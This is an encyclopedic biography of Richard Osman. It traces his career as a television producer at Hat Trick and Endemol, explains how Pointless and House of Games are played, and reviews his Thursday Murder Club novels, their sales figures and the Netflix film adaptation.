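# Richard Osman: from television producer and presenter to bestselling crime novelist

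## How did Richard Osman become a television producer?

Richard Osman (born 28 November 1970) is an English television producer, quiz presenter, novelist and podcaster. British viewers know him best from the BBC quizzes Pointless and Richard Osman's House of Games, while readers in many other countries know him from his Thursday Murder Club crime novels. He first became a presenter at 38, after about fifteen years of making television for other people to appear in.

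### Sussex and Cambridge

Osman grew up in Haywards Heath, West Sussex. His father left when he was nine, and his mother trained as a teacher to support him and his older brother Mat, who later played bass in the band Suede. The other adult in his childhood was his grandfather, a policeman who watched the Channel 4 quiz Countdown and always had a crossword in his hand. In *'I love facts'*, a 2013 interview for The Independent, O'Hagan traces Osman's taste for quizzes to his grandfather.

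While at Warden Park School in Cuckfield, Osman became a regular on Turn It Up, a Sunday evening music show on BBC Radio Sussex that relied on young volunteers. He interviewed bands for the show. He told The Sunday Post that he also sent unsolicited articles to magazines as different as NME and Golf Monthly, which often printed them.

From 1989 to 1992 he studied politics and sociology at Trinity College, Cambridge, on a full grant. He has joked that it was about the easiest degree available. But he told Shaw (2020), in *Pointless host Richard Osman*, that he uses his A-level in sociology and his O-level in statistics every day. He also said he loves a poll, and his programmes often use them. Alexander Armstrong, who later hosted Pointless, was at Trinity in the same years, but the two moved in different circles and knew each other only to say hello to. They became friends later, when Armstrong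 was working in comedy and they kept running into each other.

Osman wanted to be a sportswriter. He left university without a plan, saw an advertisement for a television researcher, and applied for a job he had not known existed. Researchers are junior staff who check facts and find guests and contestants. He joined a small production company and, by his own account, knew within a week that he had found the right career. He soon moved to a bigger company, Hat Trick Productions.

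### How a production company makes money

A company like Hat Trick sells programmes to broadcasters such as the BBC, ITV and Channel 4. The broadcaster commissions a series and pays an agreed price, which covers the cost of making it plus a fee for the company. That fee is modest on a cheap daytime quiz. Owning the rights matters more in the long run, and independent British producers have mostly kept them since the Communications Act 2003 strengthened their position against the broadcasters.

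The owner of a programme's rights can sell the finished episodes to foreign channels, which dub or subtitle them, or license the format, meaning the fixed rules and structure, so that a foreign producer can remake the programme with a local host and contestants. The buyer of a format typically pays a fee per episode and receives a manual, known as a bible, which sets out the rules, set, music and casting. Copyright law gives the bare idea of a game little protection, so much of what the buyer pays for is know-how. Quizzes suit this business very well because new questions are easy to write, whereas jokes may not translate.

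Osman has been a producer, an executive producer and a creative director, sometimes at the same time, and this has caused a good deal of confusion about his career. A producer runs a programme day to day, including its staff, script and budget. An executive producer has overall editorial or business responsibility, deals with the channel, and may oversee several programmes at once. A creative director works for the company as a whole, developing and pitching new programmes. None of these titles means that the holder invented a particular show.

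### Hat Trick: one export and one flop

Osman spent five years at Hat Trick, a company specialising in comedy that Rory McGrath, Jimmy Mulville and Denise O'Donoghue founded in 1986. In 1995 he was programme associate on 12 episodes of Whose Line Is It Anyway?, the Channel 4 improvisation show. British comedy programmes tend to give that title to people who supply and shape material. The show was well established before he arrived, but working on it gave him a close view of what a format can earn. In the late 1990s Hat Trick took it to the American network ABC, where it ran for seven years, according to Mishcon de Reya (2019), a law firm that interviewed Mulville for a podcast.

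The first format he created was If I Ruled the World, a BBC Two panel game that parodied politicians. He produced it with Anne Marie Thorogood. Clive Anderson presented, and the comedians Graeme Garden and Jeremy Hardy led a blue party and a red party. In one round, players had to answer political questions without saying "yes" or "no". In another, a captain had to oppose whatever the other side proposed, however sensible. Tim Brooke-Taylor, a guest on Hardy's team, once suggested that the BBC should repeat The Goodies, the comedy series that had made him and Garden famous. Garden had to disagree, so he said the time to repeat it had been ten or fifteen years ago. Another round asked the panellists to guess the most popular answer in a poll of the studio audience. The audience also voted for the winning team.

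The BBC showed 14 episodes in 1998 and 1999 and then stopped. BBC Two's controller, Jane Root, reportedly accepted that it was a great show but thought it did not fit the channel's direction. The Swedish channel TV4 launched its own version, Parlamentet, in 1999, which has run to 23 series and won several awards. Norwegian and Danish versions followed. Foreign versions like these meant the format's owner could go on earning from the programme after it had ended in Britain.

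Osman created Boyz Unlimited, a six-part Channel 4 sitcom of early 1999, with Matt Lucas and David Walliams, who had yet to make Little Britain. Osman took the writing credit. The series followed an armed robber who gives himself a year to put together a boy band. Lucas and Walliams had expected to star, but they fell out with Hat Trick before filming began. Walliams later wrote in his memoir *Camp David* that Lucas and Osman had not got on either. A young James Corden took the part that Lucas had written for himself. Ratings and most reviews were poor. The series was also unlucky to follow a similar Channel 4 show, The Young Person's Guide to Becoming a Rock Star, by only months. Osman told GQ in 2021 that the failure had dented his confidence as a writer for years.

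Osman co-created and co-wrote Bromwell High, an adult cartoon about three troublemaking girls at a dreadful south London school. Hat Trick made it with a Canadian company, Decode Entertainment, and it reached the screen in 2005, after Osman had left Hat Trick. Channel 4 never showed the whole run, but foreign channels from the Netherlands to New Zealand bought it. They bought finished episodes, which is a smaller business than selling a format that a dozen countries each remake for years.

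### Endemol, and what he did not invent

At 29, Osman joined Endemol UK, the British arm of a Dutch group built on formats, which hired him to think up new ones. He rose to creative director, though he was not the only person with that title. His publisher's biography, Hachette UK's *Richard Osman*, describes him as "a creative director", and World Screen's *Leadership Shakeup for Endemol Shine UK’s Central Creative Team* reports that Nick Mather, a co-creator of Pointless, became creative director of the central creative team in 2015. Osman's main credits from these years, excluding the quizzes he presented, show how much the job varied.

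| Programme | Channel and years | Osman's role |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Hour Quiz | ITV, 2004 | Creator and producer |
| Ban This Filth | Channel 4, 2004 | Executive producer, 6 episodes |
| 8 Out of 10 Cats | Channel 4, 2005–2017 | Executive producer, 41 episodes; edit producer, 1 episode |
| You Have Been Watching | Channel 4, 2009–2010 | Executive producer, 15 episodes |
| Total Wipeout | BBC One, 2009–2011 | Script editor, 36 episodes; programme associate, 9 episodes |
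| Channel 4's Alternative Election Night | Channel 4, 2010 | Executive producer |
| 10 O'Clock Live | Channel 4, 2011–2013 | Executive producer, 33 episodes |
| 8 Out of 10 Cats Does Countdown | Channel 4, 2012–2018 | Executive producer, 16 series |
| Prize Island | ITV, 2013 | Creator |

Some of these shows were a natural fit for him. 8 Out of 10 Cats is a comedy panel game about opinion polls, and its spin-off put the same comedians into the quiz his grandfather used to watch. The satirical show 10 O'Clock Live was further from his usual work. Channel 4 ordered it after the success of the channel's comic coverage of the 2010 general election, as TV Guide's *From Million Pound Drop to Big Brother and a number of flops* recounts. Osman was executive producer of both the election coverage and the series.

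Profiles have tended to credit him with much more than this. The Sunday Post called him the genius behind Deal or No Deal, Total Wipeout and Million Pound Drop, among others. Shaw said he helped create Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?, Big Brother and The Million Pound Drop. Checking does not support most of these claims.

Osman worked as one of Endemol UK's producers on the British version of Deal or No Deal, which the company adapted for Channel 4 in 2005. His precise title on the show is unclear, but he did not devise the game, which is Dutch and which Endemol already had on air in the Netherlands. The contestant holds a sealed box containing an unknown sum, opens other boxes to see which sums are out of play, and decides whether to accept a banker's offer for the sealed box. Osman also worked, mainly on the script, on Total Wipeout, the British version of Wipeout, an American show with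 an obstacle course over water and mud.

The Million Pound Drop came from Endemol UK. Its contestants start with a million pounds in cash, spread it over trapdoors that each represent a possible answer, and lose whatever they put on the wrong ones. *Endemol Shine UK creative chief exits*, a report in the trade magazine TBI Vision, credits the format to David Flynn, who joined Endemol as an intern in 1999, and ranks it among the biggest earners in world television. Osman was a senior colleague of Flynn's and may well have helped develop it, as people in a creative department do, but that would not make him its creator.

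The dates rule out the other two claims. Who Wants to Be a Millionaire? came from a rival company, Celador, in 1998, when Osman was at Hat Trick. Big Brother began in the Netherlands in September 1999, two months before he turned 29. Osman still had a solid record, because a format house depends on adapting, casting and polishing other people's games, and the company trusted him with a lot of that work. The formats he came up with himself did less well, at least until Pointless, which he devised with several colleagues.

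### 24 Hour Quiz and Prize Island

24 Hour Quiz was an attempt to combine a quiz with Big Brother. Three contestants lived together in a "Quiz Pod" in a London studio and answered multiple-choice questions for at least 16 hours a day, usually for £1 per correct answer. ITV broadcast three programmes about them every weekday. At 1pm, fourteen challengers played head-to-head, and the first in each pair to answer wrongly went home, leaving seven. At 5pm, those seven competed until one remained, who then faced the pod resident with the lowest score over the previous two hours. In this final, each player had four passes and could swipe one after every correct answer. The first to find the pass that lit up green won. A winning challenger moved into the pod, and the beaten resident left with the money earned so far. A late-night edition doubled the stakes and often put the residents in fancy dress,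 and ITV2 showed a live feed from the pod during the day.

The show's appeal is hard to see. A thousand correct answers might be worth about £1,000, and most of the footage was of tired people sitting down. In a look back at 2004, the website TV Cream counted it among the year's most lifeless shows. Support groups reportedly objected to the treatment of contestants, and producers removed one resident for threatening behaviour. By most accounts, ITV pulled the show after five of its planned seven weeks because of low ratings and this criticism. However, the listed run of 105 episodes between 16 February and 2 April is exactly three per weekday for seven weeks, though these may be the planned numbers. There was no second series. In a 2012 article for The Guardian, Osman put it among the worst game shows in British history.

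Prize Island, nine years later, had a bigger budget. Four pairs of friends or relatives competed on Bazaruto Island, off Mozambique, in games such as Coconut Superstore and Swiss Family Plumbing. The prizes they uncovered, from televisions to holidays, accumulated over the rounds, and one pair was eliminated after each. The last pair played for a new car with £50,000 locked in its boot, and three of the six winning pairs got it. Osman devised the show, but Andy Rowe was its executive producer and Emma Taylor its producer. Armstrong presented it with Emma Willis.

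The crew filmed the series in October 2012, and ITV planned to broadcast it the following spring, opposite the BBC's singing contest The Voice. It did not air that spring, and by June 2013 newspapers were reporting that ITV might never show it. It began on 27 October, at 5.40 on a Sunday afternoon, and drew 1.5 million viewers, 32% below the average for that slot. ITV showed the six episodes and ordered no more, which is unsurprising given the ratings and the cost of the desert island setting. By then Pointless was a hit, so the failure hurt Osman much less than Boyz Unlimited had. In Prospect's *Richard Osman* (2025), he said that he had had "enough failures to now have a hit and be grateful for it".

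### Leaving Endemol

Osman kept the office job for eleven years after he became a presenter. In September 2020, when his first novel came out, he was still working on ideas for the next quiz. By then the French group Banijay had bought Endemol's parent company. On 21 December he announced on Twitter that he was leaving, as King (2020) reported in *RICHARD OSMAN From ‘Pointless’ Reveals He Is Leaving His ‘Real Job’*. He would keep presenting Pointless and House of Games, and he wanted to create new shows with new people. In the same thread, which The Courier also printed, he noted that people who took him for a TV presenter had never known he had a real job.

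## How did he move in front of the camera, and how do his quizzes work?

Osman got his first presenting job while trying to sell a quiz. In 2009 he and five other Endemol UK producers, Tom Blakeson, Simon Craig, David Flynn, Nick Mather and Shaun Parry, were developing a game with the working title Obviously. They thought of it as the reverse of Family Fortunes, the British version of the American show Family Feud. Contestants would look for the least popular answers to a survey instead of the most popular. Osman told The Sunday Post that the inspiration was Beat the Nation, a 2004 Channel 4 quiz presented by Graeme Garden and Tim Brooke-Taylor, and that the team went from first idea to pitch in only four months.

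Endemol demonstrated the game by playing it for the BBC's daytime executives, with Osman filling in as the assistant. The BBC commissioned a series, now called Pointless, and asked him to do the same job on air. Osman then approached Armstrong, who had been in line to present Countdown the year before but had pulled out because he feared people would come to see him only as a presenter. Pointless looked like a smaller commitment, and Osman's presence helped persuade him. Osman thought the show would be over in six weeks. When Armstrong asked what would happen if they made 1,000 episodes, Osman, who knew as a producer that most shows fail, told him there was no chance.

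### The rules of Pointless

The producers put each question to 100 members of the public in an online survey, giving them 100 seconds to name as many answers as they can. A correct answer on the show scores one point for each person who gave it in the survey. A correct answer that nobody gave is "pointless" and scores nothing, while a wrong answer scores 100. Contestants want a low score, so they try to find correct answers that few people thought of.

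Four pairs of contestants start the game (there were five in the early series). In each of the first two rounds, each member of a pair answers once, without conferring, and the pair with the highest combined score is eliminated. Suppose contestants have to name a country in South America. The survey scores in this example are invented.

| Pair | First answer | Second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
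| A | Brazil: 84 | Argentina: 71 | 155 |
| B | Chile: 48 | Uruguay: 19 | 67 |
| C | Suriname: 2 | French Guiana (wrong): 100 | 102 |
| D | Bolivia: 31 | Paraguay: 16 | 47 |

Pair A is eliminated despite giving two correct answers, because almost everybody knows Brazil and Argentina. Pair C gets one wrong, since French Guiana is part of France, but stays in because Suriname scored only two points. In an ordinary quiz, pair A would have beaten pair C by two correct answers to one.

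This also makes guessing more interesting than in most quizzes. *How to win at Pointless* (2013), on the mathematics website The Aperiodical, set out to improve a contestant's chances, and simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. If a player is only half sure that Suriname is in South America, the guess scores 2 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 51. That is better than a safe Argentina at 71 but worse than a safe Bolivia at 31. With these figures, the player should prefer Suriname to Argentina if at least 30% sure of it, but would need to be about 70% sure to prefer it to Bolivia. Contestants can't see the survey, so they also have to estimate how much other people know. A player who goes last in the round already knows what the other pairs have scored, so a safe answer may be enough.

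The two surviving pairs, who may now confer, play a best-of-three contest in which the lower score wins each question. The winners get a pair of trophies and a chance at the jackpot. They choose a category, discuss a set of questions for up to a minute, and give three answers. If any of these is pointless, they win the money. The jackpot starts at £1,000 and grows by £250 for every pointless answer earlier in the programme. If nobody wins it, it rolls over with another £1,000 added. The record jackpot, £24,750 in March 2013, is small compared with the prizes on The Million Pound Drop but suits a daytime budget.

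### What Osman did at the desk

On Pointless, Armstrong ran the game and talked to the contestants. Osman, whom he introduced every day as his "Pointless friend", sat at a desk behind a laptop, went through the best and worst answers the contestants could have given, and added facts and jokes about them. This secondary role fit the advice of his policeman grandfather, who, Osman told O'Hagan, used to recommend being second through the door when called to a pub fight, because the first man in takes the beating.

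Osman told The Courier in 2022 that he was the only person in Britain who couldn't play along, because he had the answers in front of him. He thought constantly about the people playing at home. Shaw reports that viewers loved his habit of asking whether they had got an answer, and that he insisted the question was not an affectation. He also watched the recording as a producer would. After Channel 4 broadcast a gay slur as an answer on Countdown in 2021, Osman wrote that Pointless contestants had accidentally given two unbroadcastable answers in around 50,000, and that he had pointed it out in the studio both times (HuffPost UK, *Pointless' Richard Osman Has An 'Easy Fix' For Countdown*, 2021).

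Osman has nystagmus, a condition in which involuntary eye movements reduce vision. He finds it hard to read an autocue, the screen that shows presenters their lines, so he learns his scripts by heart. He described himself as "visually impaired" in a Radio Times interview, *Richard Osman reflects on House of Games exit* (Grenby, 2026). For the 1,000th episode of Pointless, in January 2017, he and Armstrong swapped jobs.

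### From BBC Two to BBC One

Pointless began on BBC Two on 24 August 2009. The first series averaged around a million viewers, with a peak of 1.69 million, and the second did only a little better. Before the third, in 2010, the producers reduced the number of rounds to make time for conversation between the hosts, most of which had previously been edited out. The audience then grew quickly. In 2011 the BBC moved Pointless to BBC One to replace The Weakest Link, its long-running teatime quiz. Osman assumed that the move would end the show.

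By 2013 Pointless averaged 3.6 million viewers a day, more than The Chase, which ITV showed at about the same time. A celebrity version, which started in 2011 and soon moved to Saturday evenings, reached people who were at work on weekdays. In November 2014 an edition of Pointless Celebrities drew more viewers than England's football qualifier against Slovenia, and by then the show's peak audience had passed 7 million. Pointless was still the BBC's most-watched quiz when Shaw interviewed Osman in September 2020. During that year's lockdown it aired just before the government's daily coronavirus briefing, and Osman noticed that the ratings varied depending on which politician was giving the briefing.

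Twelve other countries have made their own versions of Pointless. The French one ran for almost ten years without a second presenter, and the Danish one, which has one, has been on since 2019. The German, Italian and Polish versions also had second presenters but lasted less than a year. An American pilot never aired. The game evidently doesn't need a second presenter, and having one doesn't guarantee success. In Britain, though, the audience grew after the show began to include more of Armstrong and Osman talking, and before it moved to a bigger channel.

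Thomas Jones, reviewing Osman's novels in the London Review of Books in 2024, found the presenters "faultlessly charming" and the quiz "achingly dull". It is slow and the stakes are low, partly deliberately. Osman explained in 2012, in What to Watch's *Pointless's Richard*, that they preferred having a laugh to building up tension, and that his mother could enjoy the show even if she got only one answer right. In 2016 he cheerfully called their way of making it "slightly shoddy".

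High ratings can't prove Jones wrong, since many people leave the television on while they make dinner. Osman would probably reply, as he told Shaw, that daytime viewers are the most discerning of all because they watch every day and change the channel when bored. Some viewers were certainly paying attention. In 2014 the BBC left one episode out of a run of repeats because the programme had rejected an arguably correct answer. Viewers remembered that a pair had won £20,250 in it, and more than 1,000 of them reportedly complained.

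### House of Games and other programmes

Pointless made Osman a regular face on British television. He presented Two Tribes, a BBC Two quiz that sorted contestants into teams by their answers to yes-or-no questions about themselves, and Channel 4's Child Genius, a competition for exceptionally bright children. He was a team captain on two panel games, Insert Name Here and The Fake News Show, and appeared as a guest on many others, including Have I Got News for You and Would I Lie to You? None of these was nearly as successful for him as Richard Osman's House of Games.

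Richard Osman's House of Games began on BBC Two on 4 September 2017. The same four celebrities compete in five programmes, shown Monday to Friday, although the crew records all five in a single day and the players change clothes in between. Each programme has five rounds, drawn from a large stock of word and knowledge games. Osman and Alan Connor's 2019 quizbook contained 101 of them. Players press buzzers in some rounds and write on tablets in others, and they always play the second round in pairs.

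One of the games is Rhyme Time, in which the host asks two questions at once and the answers rhyme. If the questions were about a primate from Madagascar and the bone in the thigh, the player would say "lemur" and "femur". Every programme ends with Answer Smash, in which the screen shows a picture and a question, and the players have to run the two answers together where they overlap. A picture of a kangaroo and a question about the surname shared by the footballer Wayne and the actor Mickey would give "kangarooney". Players lose a point for a wrong answer in this round, which can change the result at the end. Both games test wordplay as well as knowledge, so a comedian who is quick with words has a decent chance against someone who knows more.

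Each day's winner chooses a prize, usually a household object with a drawing of the host's face on it. The day's placings also count towards a weekly trophy, with four points for first place, then three, two and one, and double points on Friday. A player who wins on each of the first four days has 16 points, but can still lose the trophy by 20 points to 18 if they finish last on Friday and a rival who came second on the other four days wins. Later series added weeks for past champions and "Redemption" weeks for people who had never won a day.

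The BBC tried a primetime version, House of Games Night, on BBC One in 2020 and 2021 but dropped it after two series, while the original kept its audience. *The last comedians on Richard Osman's House Of Games* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the 2025–26 series had about 1.6 million viewers an episode, including a week of catch-up viewing. That is far fewer than Pointless drew at its height, but BBC Two is a smaller channel and fewer people now watch scheduled television.

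### Leaving the quizzes

On 8 April 2022 Osman announced that he was leaving daytime *Pointless*. In a message quoted in What to Watch's *Richard Osman quits Pointless after 13 years* (2022), he wrote that his crime novels had become so successful around the world that he could not keep up with his schedule. His last daytime episode aired on 20 July. The BBC has never appointed a permanent successor. More than 30 guests have taken turns beside Armstrong since then, and *Fresh celebrities join Alexander Armstrong for a new series of Pointless* (2026), from the show's producer, Remarkable Entertainment, announced another group in May 2026.

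Reports disagree about how many episodes he made. The Independent put the total at more than 1,300 when he left, but Osman had already spoken of 1,800 in August 2021. The series add up to 1,491 daytime episodes between 2009 and July 2022, and there have also been 357 celebrity editions, which makes 1,848. Osman's figure was closer, but he gave it early, so he must have been rounding up or including programmes that had not yet aired.

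Osman originally planned to stay on Pointless Celebrities, and new episodes featuring him aired until August 2025, although filming had ended years earlier. After reports in May 2026 that the BBC planned no new celebrity editions that year, he replied that production had stopped in 2022, as Crutchley reported in *Richard Osman responds to claims BBC's Pointless Celebrities has been axed*. Asked whether it might return, he said there would be "definitely no more from me". His date may be slightly wrong, because a reader commenting on Brig Bother's quiz-show blog post *Who is going to be the next richardosman* (2026) cited Osman's own Instagram as evidence that the crew filmed the 2,000th Pointless in February 2023. The BBC did not show that episode until August 2025.

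Osman announced on his podcast on 3 March 2026 that he was leaving House of Games. The reason was again his writing. He told Grenby that making 110 episodes a year left him unable to write for a couple of months. At five programmes a day, 110 episodes take 22 days to record, so most of the lost time must have gone on preparation and recovery. He had hosted more than 800 episodes by the end. The numbered series total 810, and four years of Christmas specials, which that count seems to omit, would bring the figure to about 850.

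Osman worried that the BBC might cancel the programme when he left and put its staff out of work, so he asked the producers to help him find a successor whom the BBC would accept. Somebody mentioned that the Welsh actor Michael Sheen would like the job. Osman joked that people usually beg you to stay when you resign, whereas his colleagues started looking forward to Sheen. Hibbs (2026) reported in *BBC airs Richard Osman's final House of Games episode* that his final week ended on 2 October 2026 with a victory for the comedian Lucy Porter and a short sketch in which he handed over to Sheen.

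Sheen took over on 5 October, and the programme is now simply called House of Games. Bennett puts his first series at 90 episodes, while BANG Premier's *Pointless Celebrities shelved for 2026* (2026) says 100. The ten Christmas episodes probably account for the difference. Two days into Sheen's run, *Michael Sheen 'outraged' at House Of Games before he took over as host* (Owens, 2026) described the reviews as universally positive.

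## How did his crime novels come about, and how well have they sold?

The crime novels that Osman gave up his quizzes to write began when he thought of setting a murder mystery in the Sussex retirement village where his mother, Brenda, lives. He had started several novels over the years and abandoned them all, but this time he kept going. Brenda was terrified at first that somebody would sue her, according to Josh Glancy's 2021 interview in The Times, which The New Zealand Herald reprinted.

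When the first book came out in 2020, The Sunday Post gave a slightly different account, reporting that Osman got the idea while visiting a friend's mother. He may have been protecting his own mother's privacy, given her fear of being sued. He has since credited her village, and in Saga's *Richard Osman on his best-selling Thursday Murder Club series* (2025) he said she still lives there and that he spends a lot of time with her neighbours.

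Osman noticed that other people overlooked and underestimated the residents, although many had led extraordinary lives. He thought this would make them very good detectives. In The Thursday Murder Club, four residents of Coopers Chase, a luxury retirement village in Kent, meet every week to go over unsolved police cases. Elizabeth was an MI6 agent, Joyce a nurse, Ron a union organiser and Ibrahim a psychiatrist. In a 2022 interview with Kirkus Reviews, Osman compared them to Enid Blyton's Famous Five, the child detectives he grew up reading about. They also owe a good deal to Agatha Christie, whose Miss Marple first appeared in a story about a weekly club that discusses unsolved mysteries and has a member called Joyce.

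### The auction

Osman wrote the book in secret over 18 months. He first showed it to someone in 2019, and within a month Viking, part of Penguin Random House, had beaten nine other publishers in an auction for the rights. The trade magazine The Bookseller reported that Viking paid a seven-figure sum for two novels. Such a payment is normally an advance on royalties, so the author keeps it even if the book sells poorly, but earns nothing more until the royalties have covered it. Viking therefore bought the sequel before anyone knew how well the first book would sell.

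The deal covered Britain and the Commonwealth except Canada, which left Osman's agent, Juliet Mushens, free to sell the book elsewhere. Pamela Dorman Books won a separate American auction with a six-figure bid. The German publisher Ullstein also paid six figures in a pre-empt, an offer good enough to prevent an auction. Viking bought a third and fourth novel in the week the first came out. In 2022 it bought four more, two for the same series and two for a new one, as LoveReading reported.

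### How the novels work

Osman begins with characters and finds the plot later. He told NPR, in *A bodyguard battles a ChatGPT-wielding supervillain in 'We Solve Murders'* (WCBE), that he writes conversations between his characters until one of them says something interesting. He created the novelist Rosie D'Antonio only because Amy, the bodyguard in *We Solve Murders*, needed a client. After one scene, he liked Rosie so much that he turned his planned detective duo into a trio. He thinks people "fetishize plots", when what matters is why a reader should care what happens.

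The first Thursday Murder Club novel has 115 chapters in 400 pages, or about three and a half pages each. Joyce tells part of the story in her diary, while other chapters follow the rest of the club, the police and the suspects in the third person. The reader therefore knows more than any single character, and Osman can leave a scene as soon as it has served its purpose. Joyce is the club's newest member, so the others have to explain things to her.

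She replaces Penny, a retired detective in the late stages of dementia, whose old files supply the club's cases. Then someone bludgeons a builder, Tony Curran, to death in his kitchen. The owner of Coopers Chase wants to expand it, which would mean digging up a graveyard. Almost everyone in the book has a reason to protect the graveyard, so almost everyone is a suspect. The club gradually draws out their secrets, with help from two local police officers.

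By tradition, a detective story should give readers a fair chance to solve it. Osman told NPR that "there's always clues", and that he never makes a thoroughly lovely character a murderer for no reason. Jones found the ending of the first novel both surprising and obvious in hindsight. But he also noted in his London Review of Books essay that Elizabeth can call on old intelligence contacts for almost anything, including the police forensic service's emails, which helps Osman get past holes in the plot.

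The books mix jokes with illness and grief. One chapter may make fun of a detective who "really took the expression 'plain clothes' seriously", and another may follow Elizabeth's husband, Stephen, who has dementia. Osman told Saga that loneliness, grief and dementia are everyday subjects in a retirement community, so leaving them out would make the characters less real. This is partly why he dislikes the label "cosy crime", meaning murder mysteries with little graphic violence, often solved by amateurs in a small community. In Echo Live's *Books* (2025), he objected that terrible things happen in his novels all the time. The novels still fit that definition, but the label would not lead a reader to expect a storyline about dementia.

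Osman writes upstairs at home, with the door shut unless his cats yell at him. He calls writing hard work and presenting a fairly easy job. He told Glancy that he could not write in the evening after a day's filming. In September 2026 he told The Irish Times that his audience would like two books a year, but that this is impossible, so he writes one.

### What the sales figures count

The best British figures come from Nielsen BookScan, which collects sales data from shops' tills. Osman's novels come out on Thursdays and the chart week ends on Saturday, so his "first week" figures cover only three days.

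| Novel | Published | UK sales in first week |
|---|---|---|
| The Thursday Murder Club | September 2020 | Just over 45,000 |
| The Man Who Died Twice | September 2021 | 114,202 |
| The Bullet That Missed | September 2022 | 127,743 |
| The Last Devil to Die | September 2023 | 146,919 |
| We Solve Murders | September 2024 | 102,257 |

The Bookseller reported at the time that the first book had become the fastest-selling adult crime debut since BookScan's records began. By late 2021 the claim had grown, and Glancy called the book the fastest-selling crime novel of all time. The fourth book has a stronger claim to a record. According to Mushens Entertainment's *The Last Devil to Die by Richard Osman breaks records* (2023), no British author's hardback novel had ever sold faster, and only four novels by anyone had sold more in their launch weeks. We Solve Murders, which has new characters, had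 launch-week sales 30% lower, but still sold over six times as many copies as the book in second place.

In the week before Christmas 2020, the first novel sold 134,514 copies, three times as many as in its first three days and about twice as many as Barack Obama's memoir A Promised Land. That made Osman the first debut novelist to have the Christmas number one, according to Sports Mole. By autumn 2024, his novels had spent 71 weeks at the top of the chart for new fiction, or one week in every three since the first came out, according to The Bookseller.

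The totals are harder to compare because they cover different books and places.

| Date | Copies sold | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Almost 700,000 | First novel, UK |
| September 2022 | More than 2.1 million | First novel, UK, hardback and paperback |
| September 2023 | More than 10 million | Four Thursday Murder Club novels, worldwide, all formats |
| March 2025 | 10 million, including 7 million in the UK | The same four novels |
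| September 2026 | Nearly 20 million | All his books |

The 2022 total combines Penguin Random House's own hardback figure with paperback sales because, according to The Bookseller, BookScan could not measure sales properly during the lockdowns. The 2023 total also came from the publisher. Prospect's March 2025 figure was probably out of date, since the same four books had passed 10 million eighteen months earlier and were still selling. Osman's sales took about three years and two more novels to double to the "nearly 20 million" that Grenby reported in September 2026, not the year and a half that Prospect's figure would suggest.

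### How much did television fame help?

Osman had worried about this from the beginning. When he first approached Mushens, he begged her to tell him if she was interested only because he was famous. Some critics were also suspicious. A reviewer in Glancy's newspaper doubted that anyone would have published the first novel without a celebrity's name on the cover, and called the second one's plot "so hackneyed that it is hard to read without yawning".

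His fame must have helped at the start. An agent is likely to read a well-known presenter's manuscript quickly, and newspapers and bookshops have a reason to give the book space. It is hard to imagine an unknown author selling 45,000 copies of a first novel in three days. But television fame doesn't guarantee sales like Osman's. The chat-show host Graham Norton published a novel in the same week as We Solve Murders, and The Bookseller's chart report implies that it sold fewer than 10,000 copies, less than a tenth of Osman's total. By then, many people were buying Osman's books because they had liked the earlier ones.

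Osman cites interest from Amblin, Steven Spielberg's production company, as evidence that the book could succeed without his fame. He told Prospect that Amblin made its offer while publishers were reading the manuscript, and that Spielberg "had no idea who I was". This was when he first felt able to relax and think of himself as a writer. The trade reports suggest a different order. The Bookseller reported Amblin's purchase of the film rights in 2020, before the novel came out but the year after Viking had bought it. Amblin may have shown interest earlier, but by the time of the deal it would have known that ten publishers had competed for the book. It also outbid 13 rivals for the film rights. Spielberg's opinion still gives Osman's claim some support, because he had no reason to care about a British quiz presenter.

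The American sales are better evidence. An early report in Kirkus Reviews described Osman as largely unknown in the United States, yet his first two novels were New York Times bestsellers. The fourth reached number one on the paper's combined print and e-book fiction list. Mushens Entertainment's *Richard Osman continues to break records with his new series* (2024) reported that We Solve Murders reached number two after only part of a week on sale. His American publisher knew about the British auction, but ordinary American readers probably did not know that he was on television.

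If Prospect's figures are right, seven in ten copies of the first four novels sold in Britain, which has about a fifth of the population of the United States. Osman's fame in Britain and the books' Britishness probably both explain some of that difference. The novels are full of references to shops such as Robert Dyas that mean little to most foreigners.

Jones suggested another cause, that the first novel offered an escape from Covid when people had the time and money for hardbacks. Osman called the pandemic a red herring and said that people always like warm stories. The launch figures partly support him, because each of the next three books started faster than the one before, even though lockdown had ended before the second novel came out. The pandemic may well have helped the first novel find readers, as television did, but they still had to enjoy it enough to buy the second.

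### What the critics thought

Plenty of reviewers liked the books. Kirkus called the first novel "a top-class cozy infused with dry wit", and Christina Hardyment praised its "ingenious plot" in The Times. Jones thought it hard to fault given what Osman was trying to do, but compared it to a packet of crisps, enjoyable and full of "empty calories". He also noted that it leaves out much of modern Britain, including food banks, Brexit and failing hospitals. Glancy found it pacey and sharp but could not understand the fuss.

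Osman told Glancy that he would never win over all the highbrow critics and was "proudly middlebrow". The only criticism that had bothered him came from his mother, Brenda, who loves Hilary Mantel and had told a reporter that she found his writing "quite staccato".

### The Netflix film

The film took five years to come out. Amblin first hired Ol Parker, who made Mamma Mia! Here We Go Again, to write and direct it, with filming due to begin in spring 2022. By the time Netflix announced in 2024 that it had joined the project, Chris Columbus, director of Home Alone and the first two Harry Potter films, had taken over. Katy Brand and Suzanne Heathcote wrote the screenplay. Helen Mirren plays Elizabeth, Pierce Brosnan plays Ron, Ben Kingsley plays Ibrahim and Celia Imrie plays Joyce. David Tennant plays the owner of Coopers Chase, and Osman's wife, Ingrid Oliver, plays Joyce's daughter.

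Osman seems to have had little formal part in making the Netflix film, despite his years as a producer. The Bookseller said in 2020 that he would be an executive producer, but neither the 2024 announcement nor Netflix's later announcement of the supporting cast lists him as one. He told Echo Live that the cast would not affect the books, because the characters were so real to him that not even "the mighty Helen Mirren" could replace his Elizabeth.

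The film opened in some cinemas and reached Netflix about a week later, on 28 August 2025. Goalhanger, the company that produces Osman's podcast, calls it "record-breaking" without saying which record it broke. The record is probably a British one. According to Barb, which measures British television audiences, 6.58 million people watched the film in the last week of August, more than watched anything else. informitv (2025) suggested that it might be the first feature film to top the British weekly ratings this century, but noted that audiences are usually smaller at that time of year. *The Thursday Murder Club becomes Netflix's biggest hit of the Summer* (Ross, 2025) reported that the audience had reached 9,958,000 after 28 days, over 4.4 million more than the next programme, the ITV drama *I Fought the Law*.

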